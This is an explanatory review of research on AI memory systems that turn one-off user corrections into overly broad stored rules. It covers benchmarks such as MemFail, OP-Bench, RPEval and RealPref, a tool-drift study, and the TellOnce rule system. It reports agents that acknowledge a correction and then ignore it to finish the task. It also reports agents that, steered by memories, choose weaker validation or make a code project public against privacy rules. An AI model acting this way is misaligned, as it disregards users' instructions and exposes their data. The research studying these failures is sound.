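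Including a reason can broaden a rule as well as narrow it. In *Current state of my Claude Code memory files*, the programmer found that rules without reasons were "brittle on edge cases", while Claude seemed to extend rules with reasons to related situations on its own. One note told Claude to update the description of a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) after changing its contents. Claude left the title out of date, so the programmer had to add the title to the rule. They came to think that a clear reason would have prevented this, but admitted that the idea might be "wishful pattern-matching".

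In that case, the user wanted the wider rule. But if the reason is "because we're in a hurry", the same kind of reasoning could lead Claude from skipping tests to skipping a security check. A reason limits a rule best when Claude can tell in a later session that the reason no longer holds, as with an outage.

### What users have reported

The programmer's ten rules show how a correction turns into a note, but most of them started as repeated complaints. The programmer had told Claude to combine its changes into one commit so often that "it became a tic". Now the programmer says something like "next time, squash before opening the PR", and the saved rule begins "Always squash to a single commit". "Next time" literally means one occasion. This programmer meant "always", but someone else using the same words might not.

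Their rule about automated checks comes closer to overgeneralisation. Claude had been fixing each failed check on a pull request as it appeared, which set off several rounds of checks for what should have been one fix. Under the resulting note, Claude waits for all the checks to finish. The note needs an exception for when a broken workflow file is blocking all the other checks. The account describes only one such pull request, so the rule may come from a single incident. The programmer did want a lasting rule, though, and the fault was the missing exception.

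Memoir's *The 5-second answer that was wrong*, an undated essay from the maker of a rival memory tool, describes a note that led Claude to a wrong answer. The test used Apache Sedona, software for processing geographic data. Its nearest-neighbour searches require a particular method of dividing the data, while its other spatial joins use whatever method the user has configured. After Claude worked on the nearest-neighbour code, the tester told it to always use that code's method for spatial joins, called this "our project standard", and asked it to save the rule.

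In a new session, the tester asked which method to use for a different kind of join and told Claude to refer to any project rules. Claude recommended the saved method after 5 seconds. It had searched for the method's name, found it in the nearest-neighbour code, and treated that as confirmation. Without the note, Claude read several source files and correctly recommended the configured method after 103 seconds.

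Each condition was run only once, and the second prompt strongly encouraged Claude to use the note. More importantly, the user's instruction was already too broad, so Claude did not have to broaden it. Recording the user's stated reason would have made the problem worse, since "our project standard" supports applying the rule everywhere. The reason for limiting the rule, that nearest-neighbour searches need a certain kind of index, was in the technical details, not the request.

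Neither account clearly shows Claude turning a remark meant for one task into a general rule, and neither includes a response from Anthropic. But Anthropic has reported a similar problem with its own instructions. It used to instruct Claude, in Claude Code's system prompt, to write no comments in code by default. In July, Anthropic explained that this had been wrong for some requests, because users have their own preferences and very complex code may need longer comments. For newer models, it replaced the rule with an instruction to match the surrounding code. The programmer with ten rules had saved "Default to writing no comments" as a memory in the spring, to make Claude follow the old instruction more reliably. That memory still applies unless the programmer or Claude has since changed it.

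## Experiments on feedback and preferences applied too widely

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment on overgeneralised feedback, appeared in February 2024, the month OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT. It studied general feedback that users put into words, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to the boss. The easiest way to apply such feedback is to add it to the prompt, which is also how a memory feature applies a stored note. Models then followed the feedback in unrelated replies, even when the user had specified the occasion. A carefully worded note therefore does not guarantee that a model will apply it only where it is relevant.

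Their own method, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), changes the model's parameters instead of its context. A language model first writes practice requests. The feedback covers some of them, such as an email to the boss, but not others, including near misses such as an email to a friend. For the covered requests, training makes the model prefer a reply that follows the feedback over its original reply. For the others, the model is trained to keep giving its original reply. C3PO followed the feedback about as well as prompting did and reduced overgeneralisation by 30%.

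C3PO requires the feedback's scope to be known before training starts. That scope is explicit in the request about the boss but missing from "skip the tests, just patch it." If the practice requests applied that instruction to all coding, training would store the mistake in the model's parameters, where it would be harder to find than in a list of notes.

### Broadening a preference while writing it down

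*MemFail*, the benchmark that tests summarisation, storage and retrieval separately, has strict rules about wording. Garg and colleagues count a stored preference as faulty if it has become too general to identify, as when a liking for sushi becomes a liking for "Asian food". They also count a stored condition as faulty if "after 5pm" has become "in the evening", or "when raining" has become "in bad weather".

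The study tested four memory systems: Mem0, which extracts short facts; A-MEM, which writes longer descriptive notes; StructMem, which builds a graph of people, things and their relations; and SimpleMem, which compresses conversations. One task uses 100 rules about invented people or pets, each in two versions. In the easy version, one sentence contains the whole rule. The hard version, which is closer to how users often give corrections, spreads the behaviour, the condition and the link between them over three sentences in a short essay.

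All four systems lost or altered important details in the hard version. For example, a character named Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The notes mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart on the workshop wall, but left out the threshold. The model then hedged about whether Thorne would start one at 5 out of 10, although the correct answer was no.

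Garg and colleagues chart each system's error rates without printing the numbers, but a sample they checked by hand gives a rough idea of the scale. Of 364 pieces of information, pooled across systems and tasks, the systems failed to store 56. Of the 308 they did store, 52 (17%) had lost or changed an important detail. The 17% includes every kind of damage, not only broadening, and it leaves out some lost conditions. For example, one note recorded that Pixel often watches birds from the kitchen windowsill but not that Pixel does so *only* there, and the benchmark classed this as a storage failure.

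StructMem handled conditional rules well but did badly when a question required several preferences at once, such as all the hats a user likes. Mem0 showed the opposite pattern. In the task that required several preferences, whose grading rules include the sushi example, most failures came from retrieval, so broadened preferences were apparently not the main problem.

Using a stronger model to write the notes, one possible fix for lost conditions, did not improve accuracy in these tests and sometimes reduced it, partly because stronger models could write overly long notes. Retrieving more notes also helped little when the notes had already lost the relevant detail. Storing whole conversations avoids that loss, and the baseline that did so was at its strongest on conditional rules. But it used far more text than most of the systems and was weak at collecting scattered facts.

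MemFail measures how well a system words a note and assumes that the information is worth saving. A system that faithfully saved every passing remark would lose no points. The benchmark can therefore show how "skip the tests during an outage" might be saved as "skip the tests", but not whether a system would recognise that the remark did not need saving.

### Bringing a good note into the wrong reply

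*OP-Bench* tests how language models use memories after they are stored. It has 1,700 questions based on long conversations with 20 users, and compares six models without memory and with memory supplied in four ways. It scores them on three faults: mentioning personal details that the question doesn't call for, siding with the user against the facts, and giving nearly the same answer to different questions.

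Adding memory lowered the average score by between 26.2% and 61.1%. That average gives the three faults equal weight, but only one of them, mentioning unneeded personal details, is closely related to overgeneralisation. Scores for that fault could fall further. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, since it had nothing personal to mention. It scored 77.6 with simple retrieval from past conversations and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system that summarises memories.

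Another 100 questions seem related to the user's interests but are not about them. An assistant faces the same difficulty when it has a note about condolence letters and is asked to write a birthday card. On these 100 questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0 with simple retrieval and between 36.6 and 46.2 with the other systems.

In the main comparison, simple retrieval caused the smallest overall drop for all four models with detailed results, and either MemU or MEMOS, another elaborate system, caused the largest. This may be because elaborate systems remember more, which gives the model more to misuse. With GPT-4o-mini, MEMOS scored 77.9 on a separate test of recall, against 48.7 for simple retrieval. But Mem0 lowered the OP-Bench average by 44.3% even though it scored only 6.1 on recall. Filtering or compressing the retrieved notes helped only to a limited extent and often made useful personalisation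 worse.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models can judge when a preference applies. Its benchmark, RPEval, gives a model a request and a stored preference, and the model must decide whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. A search would reasonably return that preference because it is about music, but music with a strong rhythm would not help the user sleep.

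The table gives the share of cases in which people and models ignored what they should have. In the right-hand column, they had to reject every one of several preferences.

| | One irrelevant preference | Three to eight irrelevant preferences |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 0% |

The models did this badly even though they were prompted to consider whether each memory applied. Feng and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but these figures only partly support that. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 in both columns, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest model, had the lowest score with one preference and the highest with several. Four models from three developers are too few to establish a trend, and the newest, GPT-5, dates from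 August 2025. The results for Claude Opus 5 in *PairPref* suggest that newer models still have some trouble, but don't show whether they are getting worse.

Their proposed remedy, RP-Reasoner, works backwards from the user's wording. It estimates how likely each possible intention *i* is, given the request *q* and the memories *m*:

*P*(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ *P*(*q* | *i*, *m*) · *P*(*i* | *m*)

Here *P*(*q* | *i*, *m*) is the chance that a user with that intention would have chosen those words, and *P*(*i* | *m*) is how plausible the intention is for this user before they say anything. A user who wanted pounding drums at bedtime would probably have asked for them, so a plain request for sleep audio makes that intention less likely. In practice, a language model ranks the candidate intentions on each measure, and the system picks the one with the best combined rank.

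On RPEval's harder cases, this raised the share of replies that handled every preference correctly from 1.3% to 24.0%. On a set of past failures from a commercial assistant, the share rose from 48.2% to 73.4%. Only reminding the model to check whether memories applied had lowered the share on those same failures from 48.2% to 12.6%.

The same reasoning might help before an assistant writes a note. A programmer who never wants tests would be more likely to say "stop writing tests" than "skip the tests, just patch it". RPEval doesn't test this, because it starts with preferences that are already in memory.

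### From reading habits to database settings

A user can object to an odd reply in a chat, but often never sees the individual settings an agent chooses when it calls a tool. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories about someone's private life change the settings an agent chooses for work tasks.

In one of the 105 scenarios, the agent has a memory that the user skims novels, and it has to merge a large product catalogue. The agent chose "comprehensive" validation and a "deep" search for duplicates without memories, but "quick" validation and a "fuzzy" search with them. It kept the option to undo the merge in both cases.

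For each scenario, Dabas and colleagues listed the critical settings and which values were worse. They ran the agent with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that reflected a trait such as impatience or thrift. The degradation rate is the fraction of critical settings that got worse compared with the run without memories. In the catalogue example it is 2/3. Drift is the rate with trait memories minus the rate with neutral memories, which separates the effect of the trait from the effect of having any memories at all.

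Across eight models, the memories with a trait worsened an average of 38% to 83% of the critical settings, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. These are worst-case figures, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and revised them up to three times to increase the drift in GPT-5.2. They don't measure how often memories mislead agents in practice.

Some of the effect also came from memories that shared words with the tool's settings. The researchers gave each scenario memories from another scenario with the same trait, so that they shared no terms with the settings. The drift fell from 74.2 to 63.2 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43.0 to 17.7 for GPT-5.4. Shared wording therefore mattered a good deal for GPT-5.4, but both models still drifted without it.

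In the version of the experiment closest to overgeneralised corrections, a language model played a user chatting casually for three turns, and a memory system (Mem0, MemPalace or SimpleMem) selected what to keep and wrote the notes. The simulated user was supposed to limit the preference to casual interactions by the third turn. The memory systems still frequently dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general directive, and the later tool calls were again much worse than with neutral memories.

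This shows a preference losing its limits when stored and then doing harm in an unrelated task. However, the simulated user was also instructed to present the habit as a worldview and word it to survive summarisation, which strongly pushed the systems towards a general rule. The user was also describing a habit rather than asking for a change to a particular piece of work, as someone making a correction would.

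An analysis of Llama 3.3 70B suggests why a description of someone's life can act like an instruction. The memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to be, for example, impatient or frugal. When the researchers pushed the activity in the opposite direction, the model returned to the right setting in 49 of 66 cases.

Even a small share of such memories could produce nearly the full effect. This is a concern for one-off corrections, because one bad note would probably be stored among many good ones. Instructing GPT-5.4 in the system prompt to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the degradation rate from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% for neutral memories. When the agents were free to ask a question before calling the tool, they rarely did.

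A separate filter removed all the misleading memories from the benchmark, where private life and work overlap little. In 50 harder cases with more overlap, it kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones.

Some real tools have settings that make this kind of error more likely. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 as susceptible. They copied the specifications of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools into their test setup, without touching any live system, and produced drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, a memory reflecting comfort with risk led the agent to make a new GitLab code project public when health-privacy rules required it to be private.

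### When a preference should reach further

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against responding to these results by having the assistant apply every preference as narrowly as possible. Its benchmark, RealPref, has 100 invented users. Each has ten preferences that come up in past conversations and three more that a sensible listener could infer. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products.

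All seven models tested did worse on the inferred preferences than on the original ones. Reminding the models to consider the user's past preferences improved their results. With the reminder, five models did better on the inferred preferences than they had on the original ones without it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but not enough to do so.

The narrowest rule drawn from a correction is often too narrow. A user who wants fewer exclamation marks in a condolence note would probably also want fewer in a message to a seriously ill colleague. These results suggest that an assistant that stored the correction only for condolence notes might not apply it to that message.

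Models overuse preferences in some experiments and fail to extend them in others, possibly because the experiments present preferences very differently. In RealPref's test of inferred preferences, users revealed their tastes through stories and feedback spread over several sessions, within a history of about 37,000 tokens. OP-Bench, RPEval and the tool-drift experiment mostly gave the model memories directly. Models may overlook a remark in a long history but give too much weight to the same remark once it becomes a note. Other results from Guo and colleagues fit this explanation, since performance fell as histories grew longer and as users expressed their preferences less directly.

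If so, storing a correction also makes it more noticeable. "User dislikes exclamation marks" stands out more in a list of facts about the user than "Drop the exclamation marks" does in an old chat. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. A proper test would present the same preference both in an old chat and as a stored fact.

RealPref also cannot show whether its reminder makes models apply preferences where they don't belong, because its questions only cover preferences that do apply. OpenAI's internal scores for following preferences don't penalize this mistake either.

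### What people think of replies that use their memories

Most of these benchmarks rely on researchers or language models to decide when a preference belongs in a reply. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) relied on the users themselves. Its 87 participants each built a memory profile from their own ChatGPT account and recent experiences, then compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked. The same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote both replies in a pair, one with nine retrieved memories and one with none.

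The researchers used three prompts to vary how strongly they told the model to personalise. The conservative prompt told it to use memories only where they would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary prompt where they were relevant and appropriate, and the aggressive prompt wherever possible.

| Users' choice | Conservative prompt | Ordinary prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with memory | 43.3% | 38.7% | 34.6% |
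| Reply without memory | 40.6% | 41.9% | 49.3% |
| About the same | 16.1% | 19.4% | 16.2% |

There were only 821 judgements across all three prompts, so the small gaps under the conservative and ordinary prompts could easily be due to chance. The preference against aggressive personalisation is clearer. Results under the ordinary prompt also differed widely between models, which suggests that how a model uses its notes matters at least as much as whether it has them. People tended to prefer the replies with memory from Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%) and GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%), but strongly favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies without it (59.5% to 30.7%).

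These percentages don't describe everyday use, because the researchers kept only the 15 questions per person, out of about 100, for which memory changed the reply most. People could also dislike a reply with memory because of its length or format, so a vote against it isn't necessarily a complaint about a preference applied too widely. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same reply in only 51 of 75.

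Language models were poor substitutes for the users as judges. One predicted people's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, while a new model trained on the participants' choices reached 72.8%. The automatic judges also chose replies with memory substantially more often than people did. These results are a reason for caution about benchmarks that use language-model judges, including RealPref and parts of OP-Bench. Models may do better on narrower judging tasks, though. When Feng and colleagues gave a model and two people the same detailed list of personalisation errors to score, their ratings agreed closely.

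### Irrelevant preferences and one-off corrections

None of these experiments measures how often assistants wrongly store a correction meant for one reply. OP-Bench's irrelevance questions, the "ignore" cases in RPEval and the tool-drift experiment start after the decision to store a memory, and test whether a model ignores it when it is irrelevant to the request. The simulated chats start from a preference the user intended to express.

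Good results on these benchmarks wouldn't show that a model can handle such notes either. The note "User prefers not to write tests" is relevant to a new payment feature, so a model that had learned to ignore only irrelevant preferences would still leave out the tests. To include them, it would have to treat the note as possibly wrong, which these benchmarks don't reward.

Cahyono's *Remembered as Brief* comes closer, because it scores what a model decides to store after a one-off instruction. But the user in that test was asking for a short summary, not correcting a reply. Tan and colleagues look for one-off requirements recorded as preferences, but they do so to clean their own dataset. The tests for *TellOnce* use a programmer's real corrections, but only about problems that had recurred, so storing every one would usually be right.

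A direct test would mix one-off corrections with lasting ones and score both the decision to save a memory and the scope of each memory saved. If a user says "too cheerful, drop the exclamation marks" about a single letter, the assistant might do best to save nothing, but it should save something if the same words come after the user's third complaint about condolence notes.

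## TellOnce, a system that gives corrections a scope

TellOnce is an add-on for coding agents that decides whether to keep a user's correction and where it should apply. Most experiments on overused preferences include neither decision. The add-on keeps a library of rules, each with a scope and any conditions or exceptions, and checks the agent's work against them where possible. It doesn't change the agent's language model. Zhou and colleagues first described the system in June 2026, under the name Trace, and revised the paper in October with new main experiments.

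### From a complaint to a possible rule

In one example from the paper, a user says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." The code retries a network request once, and a comment explains that an old proxy server closes idle connections.

A language model first reads the message alone and judges whether it might contain something to learn, which a message like "Looks good" does not. If the message passes, the model reads it again with about the last 10,000 characters of the session and separates the behaviour the user rejected from the behaviour the user wants to keep. If the correction is still unclear, the model can retrieve up to five exact excerpts from the session.

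The model must quote the user's exact words to support each requirement. This should stop it from inventing a reason, as it could when filling in a "Why" line in Claude Code. But a quotation such as "skip the tests, just patch it" shows the requested behaviour more clearly than its scope.

It is unclear how often the first step misses a correction or detects one that isn't there. In the June version, Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured this because they had already used all their recorded corrections as a source of rules.

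### Temporary, lasting or unclear

The model then decides whether the requirement should still apply after the task ends. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary, so TellOnce stores nothing. (A refactor reorganises existing code, and dependencies are outside packages that the code relies on.) "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for the project. The requested behaviour is the same in both cases, so the model has to use the opening phrase to decide whether to store a rule.

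The same kind of phrase determines whether an existing rule changes. If the library holds a preference for concise answers, "be detailed this time" does not change it, but "from now on, be more detailed" does.

TellOnce can also defer a correction, an option Cursor's grader didn't have. If the model can't determine what the feedback means or how broadly it applies, TellOnce creates no active rule, and the agent receives nothing about the feedback in later tasks.

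In the request about workaround comments, the user specifies the scope. The stored rule covers edits to workaround explanations in that project, and it allows the agent to reword a comment as long as the comment still gives the reason for the workaround. The user didn't mention rewording, but few users would object to it.

Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions on 192 instructions. They took 24 behaviours from old correction logs and worded each in eight ways. Five wordings expressed a lasting rule, two expressed a temporary instruction, and one left it unclear when the rule should take effect. The model rejected all 48 temporary instructions, deferred all 24 unclear ones, and admitted 113 of the 120 lasting ones.

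This is the most direct evidence so far that a system can avoid storing one-off requests as rules. The test was fairly easy, though, because the wording of each instruction gave the right answer. It shows that a model can act on phrases such as "for this refactor only", but not how it handles corrections without them, and users in a hurry often leave them out. The sample is also small. A model that wrongly stored 4% of such instructions would still handle all 72 without an error about one time in twenty.

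Recording a rule accurately was harder than deciding to keep it. Two independent "semantic judges" (which may be automated or human) agreed that the behaviour, scope and activating condition all matched the instruction in 105 of the 120 lasting cases. The model presumably never admitted seven of the other 15 to memory, which leaves about eight rules that it saved with something changed.

The result also depends on the model. Gemma 4 31B handled 175 of the 192 instructions correctly in every respect, compared with 173 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 160 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku deferred 18 of the 24 unclear instructions. The main experiments ran these steps on GPT-6 Luna, which was not part of this comparison.

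TellOnce would probably treat "Skip the tests, just patch it" as temporary if the session mentioned an outage, and should defer it otherwise. Either way, the assistant still writes tests for the payment feature. A programmer who did want no tests in a prototype would have to repeat the correction and name the project.

### When a correction meets an existing rule

Before adding a rule, the model compares it with those already in the library. It can keep, revise, or replace an existing rule, or split a message that contains several requirements. It may remove an old requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it.

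The June version illustrates this with a rule about deleting log files at the end of a project. If the user later exempts scratch logs in a temporary folder, the rule gains an exception. If the user says to keep the logs for replay, a new rule replaces the old one.

In 16 cases from three users' correction logs, the model chose the right kind of update 15 times, and in 13 of those it also chose the right existing rule. It made mistakes mainly when several rules were closely related. The sample is too small to show much more than that the step usually works. According to the June version, a user who wanted to restore a wrongly replaced rule had to edit its file by hand.

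### A rule that can send work back

TellOnce next tries to turn the rule into a check. Ordinary code can check simple global rules that have no conditions or exceptions. A language model checks rules that need interpretation, using a specification of when the rule applies, what evidence the model needs and what counts as a violation. If TellOnce can't check a clear rule reliably, it keeps the rule as guidance for the agent.

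To validate a check, one model call writes three to nine test cases, including some the rule doesn't apply to. Another call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. If any label differs from the expected answer, or the check gets any case wrong when it runs, TellOnce rejects the check and can try again for up to three rounds.

This made the system cautious. In a separate test of 31 rules, 19 could not be judged from what the software could observe, and TellOnce declined to build a check for any of those 19. Only 8 of the other 12 got a check that passed all its cases. In another test, the language-model checker judged 45 of 48 pieces of work correctly.

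Suppose the agent later edits the file with the proxy workaround. If it keeps the retry but deletes the explanation, the check fails and the agent has to revise the file. If it shortens the comment to "Legacy proxy drops idle connections; retry once", the check passes. The rule doesn't apply in other projects. If the software never captured the original comment, the result is "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance but doesn't block the work.

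Checks can run before an action, after the agent produces a file, or before it delivers a reply. TellOnce can ask for up to three revisions per user message, and the agent can appeal against a judgement once per delivery.

A wrong scope can therefore do more harm in TellOnce than in ChatGPT or Mem0, where a note that is too broad is only advice the model can ignore. If TellOnce stored "do not write tests" as a rule for all projects, it could send the payment feature back until the agent took the tests out. An overgeneralised rule also tends to be global, with no conditions or exceptions, and rules of that form qualify for a programmatic check. A successful appeal would let that one piece of work through but leave the rule unchanged. Zhou and colleagues report no case of this, but the design allows it, so deferring unclear feedback matters much more in TellOnce than in an ordinary memory system.

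### Choosing rules for a later task

At the start of each user turn, a model goes through the library in batches of up to 32 rules and selects those that apply. The agent receives the full rules, including their conditions and exceptions, along with an instruction that the user's current request takes precedence. A programmer who asks for tests should therefore get them regardless of what is in the library, but if the request doesn't mention tests, the result depends on which rules the model selected.

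Selection got worse as the library grew. On 16 tasks, with 47 rules in the library, the model found 93.3% of the rules that applied, and 84.8% of the rules it selected were right. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 80.0% and 70.2%. The 47 rules came from about two months of one researcher's work. At that pace the library would reach 497 in less than two years, though growth would presumably slow as more corrections repeated earlier ones.

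The second figure is the paper's closest measure of rules being applied where they don't belong. With 497 rules, about three in ten of those selected were wrong for the task. The agent can still read a rule's conditions and set it aside, so a wrong selection may not lead to overgeneralisation. One of ten programmers interviewed for *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did report this problem, saying that when the rule file becomes too bloated, the agent starts "applying things where it shouldn't".

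### Having a correction and following it

Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce mainly to solve a different problem, which is that an agent can have the relevant correction in its context and still not follow it. They call this the access–compliance gap.

To measure the gap, they used the 19 tasks built from one programmer's recurring corrections. The programmer, an AI researcher, had supplied 32 long transcripts, which yielded 142 records, each pairing a correction with behaviour that violated it. The tasks contain 29 preference checks, and their prompts left out the preference being tested. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

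| What the agent received | Preference checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit scope and checks | 70.1% |

Even when given every rule, the agents failed 45% of the checks. Some acknowledged the correction or repeated it in their plan, but then delivered work that didn't follow it. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task.

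Narrowing the list to the relevant rules made no real difference. Adding scope and checks did, but the last condition added both at once, so the diagnostic can't separate their effects. Checking probably accounted for much of the difference, since the June version describes agents getting up to three more attempts after failing a check.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in *Why Bother Me Again?*, which tested four models as personal assistants, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In one condition, the researchers told the assistant which setting the user wanted, such as short answers or no visible reasoning. For the five hardest settings, the assistants selected the right one 96% of the time, but only 59% of the replies followed it well. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. For the other 25 settings, when the assistants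 selected the right one, 95% of the replies followed it well, so the problem was mostly a few strong habits.

*Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) offers some evidence that a remark has more influence as a stored note than in an old chat. The paper uses PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user states a preference and later makes a request that it should affect. An agent with the whole conversation in its context followed the preference in 3.3% of cases. The paper's memory system, also called Leto, puts lasting preferences into a short profile. When the preference appeared in the context that Leto supplied, the agent followed it in 64% of cases, compared with 32% to 56% for other memory systems. The full-history agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and newer models may overlook less.

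### Tests on new tasks

The main experiments test whether corrections from one set of tasks improve an agent's behaviour on another. Zhou and colleagues took the tasks from two benchmarks. In ClawArena, by Ji, Xiong and colleagues (2026), an agent works through office scenarios with conflicting evidence, such as a message reporting a four-minute outage and a monitoring log showing 47 minutes. *MemoryArena* (2026) includes group travel planning, in which later requests depend on earlier plans.

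Three simulated users, each with a private profile of preferences, conditions and exceptions, corrected the agents during the learning tasks. They could give at most one extra correction per question. The researchers then froze each system's memory and ran the test tasks without further corrections. These tasks contained 474 questions from ClawArena and 415 from MemoryArena.

The table gives the share of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference that applied, averaged over the three users.

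| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | Zoro | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 99.3% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 100.0% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 99.0% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 55.4% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 57.8% | 12.6% |
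| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the lowest rate in every row. Most of the gaps are large, but the one between TellOnce and PGMem for GPT-5.6 Sol on MemoryArena is only 3.0 points, and TellOnce's results there had a standard deviation of 6.4 across users. The agents completed their tasks about as well with TellOnce as without memory. Their scores were lower with TellOnce in five of the six settings, but by at most 1.6 points.

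PGMem, the strongest competitor, comes from Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026). It links each thing it believes about a user to the events that support or contradict it, and ranks a belief partly by

(*S* + *α*) / (*S* + *C* + 2*α*)

where *S* and *C* count the supporting and conflicting items it can reach in its graph, and *α* is a small constant. This is close to the way Appelgren and Lascarides' agent weighed its candidate rules. It suits preferences that change, such as a user who gives up drinking. It suits scope less well because, as with ChatGPT's background synthesis, an exception can look like a contradiction, and here that may lower the rank of both beliefs. Choi and colleagues designed PGMem for conversation with small language models, so coding agents were also unfamiliar ground for it.

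More surprisingly, Zoro did no better on ClawArena than an agent with no memory, although it raised rule following from 51% to 80% in Ma and colleagues' own test of 36 coding sessions. Zoro attaches written rules to the steps of a coding plan and makes the agent prove that it followed each rule. This may not have helped on ClawArena because many of the questions there are multiple-choice and hardly need a plan.

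The scoring may also hide some progress. A question counts as violated if the agent breaks one applicable preference, so an agent that follows four out of five gets the same mark as one that follows none.

The figures depend heavily on the test's design. In the June version, which used different tasks and splits, the system violated preferences in 37.6% of cases on familiar kinds of ClawArena scenario, 2.0% on unfamiliar kinds, and 97.0% on unfamiliar tasks adapted from MemoryArena. Zhou and colleagues attribute the 97.0% rate to constraints that none of the learned rules covered.

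Simulated users are another source of uncertainty. The researchers checked their simulation method against 790 moments from five AI researchers' real sessions. The person had corrected the agent in 357 of them. The simulator caught 95.3% of these corrections and stayed silent in 94.0% of the other cases, but it recovered the preference behind the correction only 66.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. The result also suggests that it is hard to infer a preference from a correction, even with a profile of the user.

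### What a low violation rate leaves out

Neither the diagnostic nor the main experiments tested whether TellOnce keeps one-off corrections out of its library. The diagnostic used only recurring preferences, which were all worth storing. In the main experiments, the agent received the user's whole message, but the memory systems received only the sentences expressing reusable preferences. If a simulated user corrected a date and asked for shorter tables in future, the memory system got only the part about tables. This made the comparison fairer in one sense, since every system got the same kind of material, but it also meant the systems had no chance to mistake a one-off instruction like "skip the tests" for a rule.

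The main score counts only preferences that the agent should have followed and didn't. Like OpenAI's score for following preferences, it therefore misses cases where the agent applies a preference too broadly. An agent that put every answer in a table because the user once wanted a table for sales figures would lose no points unless the habit broke another preference or spoiled the task.

Li and colleagues found that this matters in practice. Their four simulated users, based on television characters, sometimes wanted different treatment at work and in private life. An assistant that kept its notes in a file chose the right setting 59.2% of the time, up from 49.6% without memory. But where a user's work and private preferences differed, it got both right in only 14.4% of cases, down from 21.8% without memory. In 26.9% of these cases, it carried the preference from one context into the other.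 For a private matter, one user had asked it to deal with one task at a time. The assistant filed this as a general rule and followed it at work, where the user wanted it to organise several topics together. A violation rate of the kind Zhou and colleagues use could miss many such errors.

The same limitation affects the ablation, which compares versions of TellOnce with and without certain parts. Selecting the relevant rules cut violations by only 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points, while checking often cut them by more. But the main benefit of leaving out an irrelevant rule is that the agent doesn't follow it. This score doesn't measure that, so the small reduction doesn't show that scope hardly matters.

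### Ordinary feedback and the released plug-ins

A third benchmark, SWE-Together, comes closer to normal use. TellOnce learned from 60 of its 109 coding tasks and was tested on the other 49. The simulated user had no personal profile and tried to help with the current task by answering questions, adding requirements and pointing out faults. After learning from this feedback, agents with TellOnce did better work on the new tasks than agents without memory.

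Here TellOnce apparently had to pick out lasting rules from feedback that was mostly about one task. If it had turned many one-off requirements into general rules, the later work would probably have suffered. But average quality can rise even if a few rules are too broad. The only comparison was also with no memory, so the result can't show whether the careful treatment of scope made the difference or whether any store of past feedback would have helped.

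The released version of TellOnce, a plug-in for Claude Code, is also weaker than the version tested. The experiments used a separate layer of software that could reject an action before it ran or send a reply back for revision. In the plug-in, blocking is optional and relies on programmatic checks, and a language model's judgement can only raise an alert that the agent sees with a later message. Users will probably see more violations than the experiments found. A rule that is too broad should also do less damage, because the agent can more easily ignore it.

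## How an assistant could tell local feedback from a lasting preference

When the scope of a correction is unclear, TellOnce stores no active rule. Two commercial coding tools handle this uncertainty differently. Bugbot, Cursor's code-review tool, comments on pull requests. Since April 2026 it has turned developers' responses into "learned rules", which it promotes only as evidence builds up, according to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, stores facts about a code repository and users' "implied or stated" preferences. GitHub deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days.

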